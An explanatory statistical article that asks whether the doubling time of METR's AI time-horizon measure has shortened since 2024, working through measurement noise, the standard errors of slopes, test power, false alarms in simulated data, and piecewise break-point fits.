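# Detecting a change in doubling time from short, noisy AI capability series

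## The time-horizon series and the claim that it sped up

A time horizon measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. An AI system has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people about an hour. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced the measure in March 2025 and computed it for models as far back as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The best model's horizon rose from about two seconds with GPT-2 to about an hour in early 2025, and was close to twelve hours a year later.

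Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and METR first estimated that they doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2024, the doubling time appears to be four months or less. It is hard to establish whether the pace really changed, because there are only about fourteen record-setting models up to the end of 2025, and their horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

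### Doubling time

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double. If a horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $D$ days, then after $t$ days it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}.$$

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

$$\log_2 h(t) = \log_2 h_0 + \frac{t}{D},$$

the equation of a straight line with slope $1/D$. On a log2 axis the step from two seconds to four is as tall as the step from two hours to four. Steady doubling therefore draws a straight line, and a change in the doubling time shows up as a bend.

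Dividing 365 by the doubling time in days gives doublings per year, and raising 2 to that power gives the growth factor per year. A doubling time of seven months is 12/7 = 1.71 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of 3.3. Four months is 3 doublings a year, or a factor of 8. Comparisons and averages should use the slope, measured in doublings per year. Going from seven months to four increases the slope by 75%, from 1.71 to 3. A year at twelve months per doubling followed by a year at four months gives 1 + 3 = 4 doublings in two years. That is an average of six months per doubling, although the mean of twelve and four is eight.

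An error in the slope shifts a long forecast far more than an error in the level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which METR presented the measure, gives an example. It starts from the 39-minute horizon of o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, the horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) in about 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by 4.8 years.

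### How METR computes a horizon

Producing each point in the series takes three steps, and the first is to time people on the tasks. METR's original task suite, TH1, has 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single software actions that take between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which file probably holds a password. Another 97, nearly all from a collection named HCAST, take from one minute to around 30 hours, and the last 7 are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. METR paid professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt the longer tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the completion times of successful attempts, which predicts AI performance better than the ordinary mean because completion times are roughly log-normal. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. METR relies more on estimates for the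 longest tasks in its revised suite, TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. When METR released that suite in January 2026, it reported that people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model run Python and shell commands and passes back the results. In the original study, each agent made about eight attempts at each task, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR set the threshold for success at roughly what the human professionals achieved. Models before GPT-4 fail almost every task longer than a minute, so their horizons depend on the 66 shortest tasks. GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold, and METR entered zeros for it on the longer tasks.

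The third step condenses a model's success rates into one number. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people a time $t$. Fitting the curve gives each model a steepness $\beta$ and a horizon $h$. When $t = h$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero, and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so $h$ is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A task from a family of $n$ similar tasks gets weight $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps large families from dominating the fit.

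For example, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. The ratio of about four between these horizons corresponds to a $\beta$ close to 1. When $\beta = 1$, the odds of success are $h/t$, so they are about 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, 1 to 1 on a 59-minute task, and about 1 to 4 on a four-hour task.

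The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, corrected the misreading that it is how long an AI system can work unattended. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

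A model's horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. To account for this, METR redraws task families, tasks and attempts at random, refits the curve each time, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results as its 95% interval.

### The record-setting models

The trend line tracks the best model available at each date, so it should include only models whose horizon exceeded that of every model released before them. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, a public chart built on METR's data, describes this frontier as a running maximum. On TH1, the frontier excludes Claude 3 Opus, which had a horizon of 6.4 minutes in early 2024, because GPT-4 had reached 8.6 minutes the previous November. It includes GPT-4o, which reached 9.2 minutes.

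This filter can admit a model whose record is partly due to a lucky measurement, and a record on one suite may not be a record on another. xAI's Grok 4 held the TH1 record of 109 minutes for about four weeks in the summer of 2025, but METR's January 2026 results have no TH1.1 value for it. METR also does not test every release, and its page of current estimates lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon.

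The table below lists the record-setting models up to the end of 2025. The TH1.1 horizons and their intervals come from METR's January 2026 release. METR did not re-run the models from before 2023, so the table gives their TH1 values. These come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data and lists these values without intervals. Four 2024 models also have TH1 values, taken from the same page and from Kwa and colleagues. Most release dates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

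| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 Feb 2019 | 2.4 s | – | TH1 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 s | – | TH1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 Mar 2022 | 36 s | – | TH1 |
| GPT-4 (March version) | 14 Mar 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | TH1.1 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | 6 Nov 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min | TH1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 5 min | 3–10 min | TH1.1 |
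| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | 20 Jun 2024 | 18 min | – | TH1 |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 22 min | – | TH1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 22 Oct 2024 | 29 min | – | TH1 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 39 min | – | TH1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | TH1.1 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min | TH1.1 |
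| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min | TH1.1 |

A step from a TH1.1 row to a TH1 row combines progress between models with a difference between suites. GPT-4o's time horizon is 9.2 minutes on TH1 and 5 minutes on TH1.1, so part of the apparent gap between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from the change of suite.

Every value in the table also predates a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. A penalty term in the curve fit had made all the curves slightly too shallow. METR (2026) reports in a note on its modelling assumptions that removing the term cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and those of earlier models by less. With the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. This is near the limit of what the present tasks can measure reliably, which METR has put at 16 hours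 since May 2026.

### How the claim developed

The first version of the paper gave a doubling time of 212 days for 2019–2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The current version gives 207 days. Kwa and colleagues raised a possible speedup from the start, noting that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run line. In the first version, the models of 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days. They wrote that with so few models they could not tell whether the faster trend was noise, and they left a formal test for a change of slope to future work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) still gave a doubling time of seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

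The claim of a speed-up became firmer with TH1.1. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting years on both suites. The last two columns of the table convert the TH1.1 figures.

| Models released | TH1 (95% interval) | TH1.1 (95% interval) | Doublings a year | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 2.8 | 6.9 |
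| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1 | 17 |

The 196-day doubling time under TH1.1 comes from a stitched series that uses TH1 values for models before 2023. The claim of a speed-up depends on the two doubling times for the period from 2024 onward, and METR gave no uncertainty interval for either. Doubling times are shorter on TH1.1 than on TH1 mainly because METR changed the tasks.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the release, treats the new numbers as confirmation that the trend from 2024 on is much faster than one doubling per seven months. It puts the new pace at about 3.5 months per doubling, or tenfold growth a year. The table's three doubling times come from nested windows, so they are not independent findings. Every model released since 2024 also belongs to the two longer windows, and a few high horizons in 2025 therefore shorten all three doubling times. Among the record-setters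 listed above, the two shorter windows differ by only two models, the GPT-4 versions of March and November 2023. Dropping that pair shortens the doubling time from 131 days to 89.

Those two models matter so much because of their position in the series. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 5 minutes, about half a doubling in fourteen months. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from 5 to 320 minutes, which is six doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days. That is close to METR's fitted doubling time of 89 days. A line fitted from 2024 onward starts at the end of the flat stretch and captures only the climb, while a line fitted from 2023 averages over both. The flat stretch is uncertain, since the intervals for the first GPT-4 and GPT-4o overlap from 3 to 6.9 minutes.

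### Rival explanations

Several explanations fit this record to some degree, and more than one can be true. Let $y$ be the log2 of the horizon and $t$ the release date, so that steady doubling is the line $y = a + bt$.

- Steady growth plus noise: the slope $b$ never changed, and the recent models lie above the line because of scatter and measurement error.
- A break: at some date the slope rose and stayed higher, which is how Epoch AI reads METR's series, with a 40% acceleration in October 2024.
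- A jump: the level $a$ rose once and the old slope then resumed, as could happen if training models to act as agents gave what Kwa and colleagues call a one-time boost.
- A jump followed by a steeper slope: both $a$ and $b$ rose, so that only part of the recent pace would last.
- Gradual acceleration: the slope has been increasing all along, and the series is a curve with no particular date at which it bends.
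- A change in the measure: the models kept to their old pace, while new tasks or a flaw in the curve fit raised the recent horizons relative to the early ones.

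## Noise in the series and how many models a change of rate needs

Even if time horizons had doubled at one steady rate since 2019, the latest models would sometimes lie above the trend line by chance. Whether the bend since 2024 is too sharp to be explained by chance depends on how noisy the horizons are and how the models are spread over time. METR's published figures are enough to estimate both.

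### Three sources of error

With noise added, the steady-growth line for the log2 horizon $y$ and release date $t$ becomes, for model $i$,

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + u_i + e_i + g_i.$$

The term $u_i$ is the model's real lead or lag. A laboratory may release an unusually good model, or hold one back for three months, and more testing does not reduce this variation. The term $e_i$ is measurement error specific to one model, for instance because it was given only eight attempts per task or because the scaffold suited it badly. The term $g_i$ is shared task error, which comes from the choice of tasks and shifts many horizons together.

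In January 2026, METR ran five models on the same TH1 tasks with its old and its new testing software, which gives an estimate of the size of $e_i$. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, and the other three changed by less than 20%. The root-mean-square change is 0.36 doublings. Both measurements contribute to it, so each has an error of about $0.36/\sqrt{2}$ = 0.25 doublings. METR's published intervals imply a much larger error. GPT-5's 95% interval on TH1.1 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, which is two doublings. A 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, so GPT-5's standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) is about half a doubling. Most of the extra error comes from the choice of tasks.

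Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a suite whose one-hour tasks happen to be easy overstates the horizon of every model near that level. Kwa and colleagues found that two models' success rates across tasks had an average correlation of about 0.7. Much of this correlation arises because all models do worse on longer tasks, but a correlation of 0.38 remained after adjusting for task length and each model's ability. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. If the suite doubles every measured horizon, the trend line moves up by one doubling but its slope stays the same.

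This argument works best when the shared error is the same for every model, but the error can differ between models. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks of several hours. If the long tasks are too easy for their length, only the recent horizons rise, and the fitted line becomes steeper. An error that raises the last model's horizon by half a doubling relative to the first adds 0.07 doublings a year to the slope over the 6.8 years from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, but 0.33 over the 1.5 years from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. METR's revision of its task suite did steepen the series. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the five later models in METR's comparison rose by between 7% and 55%. The slope since 2024 therefore deserves less trust than Kwa and colleagues place in the slope since 2019.

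### What METR's intervals include

Each horizon's interval comes from a bootstrap, which randomly redraws task families, tasks and runs. The same method gives an interval for the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds and refitted the trend line in each. The middle 95% of the doubling times fell between 166 and 240 days, with a central estimate of 207.

Each round changes the tasks for all models at once, so the interval reflects shared task error as well as the luck of individual runs. It shows how the doubling time might have varied if METR had drawn other tasks of the same kind. The list of models stays the same in every round, so the interval does not reflect scatter between models or show how the doubling time might have varied if laboratories had released somewhat better or worse models, or released them on other dates. Kwa and colleagues did resample models in a separate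 check of when the trend reaches a one-month horizon, where they also varied the human completion times and the settings of the curve fit.

Omitting the scatter between models matters little for the long series. METR's TH1 interval of 162 to 223 days is equivalent to a standard error of 0.16 doublings a year. The scatter, estimated below, would contribute a standard error of 0.09. Independent errors add in squares, so including it would raise the total to only 0.18.

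The models since 2024 have no published interval to correct, but the interval for the models since 2023 gives a rough minimum for the error, because a shorter window with fewer models should not have a smaller one. On TH1.1, the interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or about 0.57 doublings a year on either side. Applying the same margin to the slope of 4.1 doublings a year since 2024 gives a range of about 78 to 103 days, before any allowance for scatter between models.

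### The standard error of a slope

The least-squares estimate of the slope is

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)\,y_i}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2},$$

where $\bar t$ is the mean release date. If the models have independent scatter with standard deviation $s$, the numerator has variance $s^2\sum(t_i-\bar t)^2$. Dividing by the square of the denominator and taking the root gives

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{S}}, \qquad S=\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2.$$

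$S$ measures how widely the release dates spread around their mean. For $n$ models spaced evenly over a span $T$, the gap between neighbours is $T/(n-1)$. The squared distances of $n$ evenly spaced points from their mean, in units of the gap, add up to $n(n^2-1)/12$. Hence

$$S = \frac{T^2}{(n-1)^2}\cdot\frac{n(n^2-1)}{12} = \frac{T^2\,n(n+1)}{12(n-1)}.$$

The span enters $S$ as a square, while for large $n$ the number of models enters only in proportion. With a scatter of 0.6 doublings, the formula gives these standard errors:

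| Models | Span | Standard error of the slope (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 months | 0.48 |
| 12 | 18 months | 0.37 |
| 6 | 36 months | 0.24 |
| 12 | 36 months | 0.18 |

Doubling the number of models in the same 18 months reduces the slope's standard error by 23%, while spreading the same six models over twice the span halves it. Models near the middle of the window have almost no influence on the slope. For example, adding a third model exactly halfway between two others leaves the standard error unchanged.

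METR ran into this problem while preparing its paper. Kwa and colleagues began with models released from 2023 on, which gave a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars. The 2024 models alone gave about three months. METR then wrote the 66 tasks of under a minute so that it could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the series back to 2019. For the record-setting models up to the end of 2025, adding those three models raises $S$ from 6 to 52 squared years. With the same scatter, this cuts the standard error to just over a third of its size.

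Data from old models improve the estimate of a single long-run slope, but they contain no information about the slope after a break. To detect a change of rate, an analyst needs good estimates of the slope before and after the break, and the series after the break is short.

### A test with six models a side

Suppose an analyst knows the break date in advance and fits a separate line to each side. There are six evenly spaced models in the 18 months before the break and six in the 18 months after it, with a scatter of 0.6 doublings. At the old rate of one doubling per seven months, that scatter equals about four months of progress. On each side,

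$$S = \frac{1.5^2\times 6\times 7}{12\times 5} = 1.575, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{1.575}} = 0.48.$$

The errors on the two sides are independent, so the difference between the slopes has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.48 = 0.68$ doublings a year. If the true doubling time fell from seven months to four, the slope rose from 1.71 to 3, a difference of 1.29, or 1.9 standard errors.

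A test at the 5% level counts a difference as a change when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the slope never changed, this happens by chance one time in twenty. Here the true difference is slightly below the threshold, so the test's power, the probability that it detects a real change of a given size, is about 48%. That figure assumes the analyst also knows the scatter. If the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same twelve models, the threshold rises to 2.31 standard errors and the power falls to about 39%. Failing to find a change with twelve models is therefore very weak evidence that the rate stayed the same.

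Researchers commonly aim for 80% power. This requires a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time. The standard error of the difference must then be 1.29/2.8 = 0.46. Reaching that standard error with the same 18 months on each side takes about 16 models per side, or 17 to 18 if the scatter is unknown.

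Extending the series requires fewer models than adding more within the same period. At the original pace of one model every 3.6 months, eight models on each side of the break are enough, because they span 25 months a side instead of 18. These numbers already allow for a jump, since two separate lines need not meet at the break date. If the break date is unknown, even more models are needed.

### The real record-setters

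The scatter of 0.6 doublings was an assumption. The fourteen record-setting models listed earlier can provide a measured value if all their horizons come from TH1, which removes the difference between suites. METR gives TH1 horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes for the two GPT-4 versions, 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 94 for o3, 138 for GPT-5 and 289 for Claude Opus 4.5. The fourteen exclude Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which have TH1 horizons but no TH1.1 ones.

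A single line through all fourteen has a doubling time of 199 days, close to METR's 196, and a scatter of 0.65 doublings. Separate lines for the models before and after the start of 2024 give the following:

| | Before 2024 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 9 |
| Span | 4.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Slope (doublings a year) | 1.66 | 3.03 |
| Doubling time | 220 days | 120 days |
| Scatter around the line (doublings) | 0.66 | 0.21 |
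| Standard error of the slope | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The slopes differ by 1.38 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.22. The difference is therefore more than six standard errors, whereas the result in the worked example was marginal. This depends heavily on the scatter among the recent models being only 0.21. The TH1 intervals for those models imply standard errors of roughly 0.45 to 0.9 doublings each, and nine independent errors of that size would almost never produce points so close to a line. But most of the width of the intervals comes from shared task error, which moves neighbouring models together and so hardly affects their distances from the line. The remaining scatter is close to the 0.25 doublings estimated earlier for error in a single model's measurement. Restricting the series to record-setters also makes it look smoother than AI progress as a whole, since a record can never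 lie below the one before it.

A more cautious calculation uses one value of the scatter for both periods. Pooling the distances from the two lines gives a scatter of 0.40 doublings, which makes the difference in slopes 4.6 standard errors. An analyst who believes the slope never changed would instead measure scatter around the single line, which gives 0.65 doublings and a difference of 2.9 standard errors. Neither calculation allows for shared task error, which may have changed the slope of the recent points. METR's TH1 interval for the models since 2023 implies a slope error of about 0.28 doublings a year. Adding this to the error of the recent slope reduces the difference to between 2.5 and 3.8 standard errors, depending on the scatter used.

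The required number of models is just as sensitive to that choice. With 18 months a side, 80% power requires six models a side if the scatter is 0.40 and about 19 if it is 0.65. The 0.65 figure includes any misfit that a real bend would cause, whereas fitting a second line removes that misfit from the 0.40 figure. So no estimate of how many models the test needs is neutral, because the main input, the scatter, depends on whether the rate changed.

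Kwa and colleagues had "only seven frontier models" for 2024–2025 when they cautioned that the faster trend might be noise, and the caution was sound in 2025. The seven record-setters in the table from GPT-4o to o3 span 338 days and have an $S$ of 0.70 squared years. At a scatter of 0.6 doublings, the standard error of their slope is 0.72, so even a slope of 3 would lie only 1.8 standard errors above the old slope of 1.71. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were released late enough that adding them triples $S$ to 2.08. This cuts the standard error by 42%, so the caution now has somewhat less force.

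### Why the effective sample is smaller than the count

All these calculations treat the break date as fixed in advance and the models as independent. In the actual series neither holds.

Analysts chose the start of 2024 as a break after seeing that the horizons of recent models lay above the trend line, and then fitted a new line to those models. Choosing the start year after seeing the data raises the rate of false alarms. If someone tries five start years, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^5$ = 23%. The tests are far from independent when their windows share most of their models, so the real figure is between 5% and 23%.

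The choice of start date also tends to make the slope too steep. A reader of the chart would place the start of an acceleration at a low point followed by a climb, and if that point is low partly because of noise, the fitted line will rise too fast. GPT-4o is the first record-setter in the window from 2024. If its true horizon was 0.6 doublings longer than METR measured, that error alone would add 0.19 doublings a year to the slope of the nine recent models. In the series since 2019, GPT-4o lies near the mean date, so the same error would change the slope by less than 0.01.

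The published estimates show this difference in stability. METR's estimate of the doubling time for the whole period has moved only from 212 days to 207 and then 196, as METR added models and corrected data. Its estimates for models since 2024 have been 104, 143, 109 and 89 days. New models and the change of suite explain part of that variation, but the fastest rate is 60% above the slowest, and all four estimates cover a period that began on the same date.

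Related models are a separate problem. Five of the nine record-setters since 2024 come from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. They include two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart, and both o1-preview and the finished o1. Such models are likely to share training data and methods, and an advance that puts one of them ahead of the trend will put its sibling ahead too. If twelve models come in six pairs, released close together, and the scatter within a pair has a correlation $\rho$, the effective number of models is

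$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{12}{1+\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, twelve models give as much information as eight independent ones. The standard error grows by 22%, so the difference in the worked example falls from 1.9 standard errors to 1.55.

Errors can be correlated across more than two models. All six record-setters from the November version of GPT-4 to o1 lie below the single line fitted through all fourteen, and the four later ones lie above it. Independent scatter would rarely produce such long runs on one side of the line. A real bend in the trend would produce them, but so would errors that drift slowly because successive models share methods and tasks. A standard error that assumes independent scatter cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

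### False alarms in simulated data

The formulas above can be checked by simulating a series with a known acceleration and seeing whether a method finds it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is Epoch AI's single score for each model. The method places models and benchmarks on one scale. A model with capability $C_m$ has a predicted score of $\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))$ on a benchmark with difficulty $D_b$ and steepness $\alpha_b$, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

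The researchers generated capabilities that rose linearly with random noise. At a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, they multiplied the slope by 2, 4 or 8. In one example, they generated 600 models over a decade and 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty, then simulated each model's scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The detection method estimated each model's capability from these scores alone, fitted two joined lines to the frontier models with the break date left free, and raised an alarm when the second slope exceeded the first by a set ratio.

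The method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models accelerated. Noise affected this delay the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The researchers were surprised that the size of the acceleration made little difference.

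Ho and colleagues then ran the method on data with no acceleration. It raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. These rates make quick detection much less valuable. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, at a 38% false-positive rate an alarm would multiply the odds of acceleration by only 1/0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a probability of 50% to 72%. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it as a monitoring tool that flags cases for further study.

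Their simulated data were also much richer than METR's series. The simulation had 600 models in a decade, or 60 a year, while METR's series has had about six record-setting models a year since 2024. In their example settings, the noise in a model's capability equals one to two months of progress, compared with four months for the 0.6 doublings of noise in the worked example. A delay of two to three months therefore does not carry over to time horizons.

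On real benchmark data from 2023 onwards, the method placed a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 capability units a year to 0.689, a ratio of 1.95. The threshold for an alarm was 2, so the method did not count this as a detected acceleration, but a first slope only about 2% lower would have triggered the alarm. The cut-off does not account for the uncertainty in either slope, and 1.95 is practically the same result as 2.05. When Ho and colleagues included the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024. The estimated speed-up is sizeable, but it has no significance level, and the method often finds speed-ups where none exist.

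### A limit for an ideal observer

Mathematical theory can also show how few observations would be enough under ideal conditions. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times. The arrival rate is constant if progress is steady, but if progress is accelerating, each improvement multiplies the rate by $e^{\ell}$, so the waiting times tend to get shorter. An observer records the first $n$ waiting times and then decides once whether progress is steady or accelerating.

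Li and colleagues prove that, for small $\ell$, the smallest $n$ that keeps both kinds of error at or below $\alpha$ is approximately

$$n^* \approx (12\,z_\alpha^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3}.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ = 5% the first factor is 3.19. The exponent follows from how evidence accumulates. After $k$ improvements, the logarithms of the two rates differ by $k\ell$, and the evidence from one waiting time grows as the square of this difference, so the total over $n$ waiting times grows as $\ell^2n^3$. For the total to reach a fixed level, $n$ must scale as $\ell^{-2/3}$, so detecting an acceleration one-eighth as strong per step takes four times as many observations.

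The same exponent applies to a trend line when models arrive at a fixed pace. Each new model then adds to the span as well as the count, so $S$ grows as $n^3$ and the number of models needed to detect a slope difference $\Delta$ grows as $\Delta^{-2/3}$. If extra models only fill in a fixed span, the number needed grows as $\Delta^{-2}$, so detecting a small difference takes far more models.

For their numerical examples Li and colleagues assume that the arrival rate rises as the 0.39 power of capability. They computed the exact minimum for four sizes of improvement, with both error rates at 5% or less:

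| Each improvement multiplies capability by | $\ell$ | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.0039 | 130 |
| 1.1 | 0.037 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.270 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.898 | 5 |

When each step is a doubling, the error rate is 6.4% after eight observations and 3.3% after nine. There have been nine record-setters since 2024, but this case assumes a much larger acceleration than the one proposed for time horizons. Each doubling raises the arrival rate of the next by 31%, so the rate has risen more than elevenfold by the time of the decision, whereas the proposed change in the slope of time horizons is a factor of only 1.75. If the arrival rate in the same model rose once by a factor of 1.75 and then stayed constant, an observer who knew both rates would need about 35 waiting times after the change to reach the same 5% error rates.

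The observer in this experiment also has several advantages that nobody tracking model releases has. The observer knows the original rate exactly. Li and colleagues suggest, without a proof, that an unknown original rate would require about 1.59 times as many observations, or about fourteen instead of nine. The observer also knows the size of the acceleration per step. If it could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations would be enough. The acceleration begins with the first observation, so the observer doesn't have to find a break date. Finally, the observer decides only once, whereas people who follow AI progress look again after each release and so have more chances of a false alarm.

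The experiment also assumes that the observer sees every improvement and knows exactly when it arrives. But a laboratory may finish a model months before releasing it, METR does not test every release, and each horizon has its own error. Li and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to count improvements with a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. A day later the collection had shrunk to 719 after someone found a sign error.

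The model's random waiting times have a standard deviation equal to their mean, so a gap three times as long as expected is fairly common. Time horizons have followed their trend more closely than that, and a test based on measured levels can use this regularity. Trend fits like METR's may therefore need fewer than nine. Nine is the minimum for an observer who sees only when each improvement arrives and who already knows everything about the acceleration except whether it is happening.

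## Fitting a break in the slope

The calculations so far used a break date fixed in advance, usually the start of 2024. In practice nobody knows the date, so analysts try many and keep the one that fits best. Choosing the date this way improves the fit even when the rate never changed, so a test for a break has to allow for that.

### The piecewise model

A piecewise fit adds one term to the straight line:

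$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + c\,\max(0,\;t_i-\tau) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\tau$ is the break date and $c$ is the change in slope at that date. The slope is $b$ before $\tau$ and $b+c$ after it. The added term is zero up to and including $\tau$, so the two lines meet there.

For a given $\tau$, ordinary least squares finds $a$, $b$ and $c$. To find $\tau$, the analyst tries a series of dates, refits $a$, $b$ and $c for each, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared distances from the line (the residual sum of squares, or RSS). The table shows part of this search for the fourteen record-setters, using their TH1 horizons throughout.

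| Break at the release of | Date | RSS | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | – | 5.11 | 199 days | 199 days |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 2.62 | 290 days | 164 days |
| GPT-4 (March version) | Mar 2023 | 3.03 | 245 days | 157 days |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 2.44 | 236 days | 141 days |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.71 | 227 days | 124 days |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 1.86 | 220 days | 113 days |
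| o1 | Dec 2024 | 2.27 | 214 days | 103 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 2.73 | 210 days | 95 days |

The best-fitting break date is 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. No date between releases fits better, but a break in September fits almost as well. A rough 95% range, made up of all dates whose RSS is no more than about 50% above the minimum, runs from September 2023 to early February 2025. Over that range, the estimated doubling time after the break falls from about 145 days to 97, so an error in the date changes the estimate of the current pace.

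Some analysts instead fit two separate lines, each with its own starting level, so that the fit can include a jump. If the horizon jumped once and then returned to its old pace, a joined fit would wrongly turn part of the jump into extra slope. On the fourteen models, the best pair of separate lines splits the series between the November version of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with an RSS of 1.61. But at the start of 2024, the later line is 0.8 doublings below the earlier one. The best available model cannot get worse, so that downward step is probably noise.

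Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method finds the break dates that minimize total squared error, then tests whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would. It sets a minimum length for each segment, because a line can fit two or three points closely even when the trend it implies is wrong. With only fourteen models, there is little room for more than one break.

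### Why an ordinary test fails

The usual way to judge an added term is to compare the reduction in squared error with the error that remains:

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{RSS}_0-\mathrm{RSS}_1}{\mathrm{RSS}_1/(n-3)} = \frac{5.113-1.711}{1.711/11} = 21.9.$$

$\mathrm{RSS}_0$ is the residual sum of squares for the single line, and $\mathrm{RSS}_1$ is the same quantity for the joined lines. If the slope had never changed and the analyst had chosen the break date before seeing the data, $F$ would exceed 4.84 only 5% of the time. That threshold is too low when the analyst chooses the date by searching the data.

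If there is no break, $c = 0$, the term containing $\tau$ vanishes, and every break date $\tau$ gives the same straight line. Standard significance tests assume that each parameter has a true value that its estimate approaches as data accumulate, but in this case $\tau$ has none. The estimated date falls wherever the noise happens to look most like a bend. The reported $F$ is then the largest of many values, so it is often high by chance.

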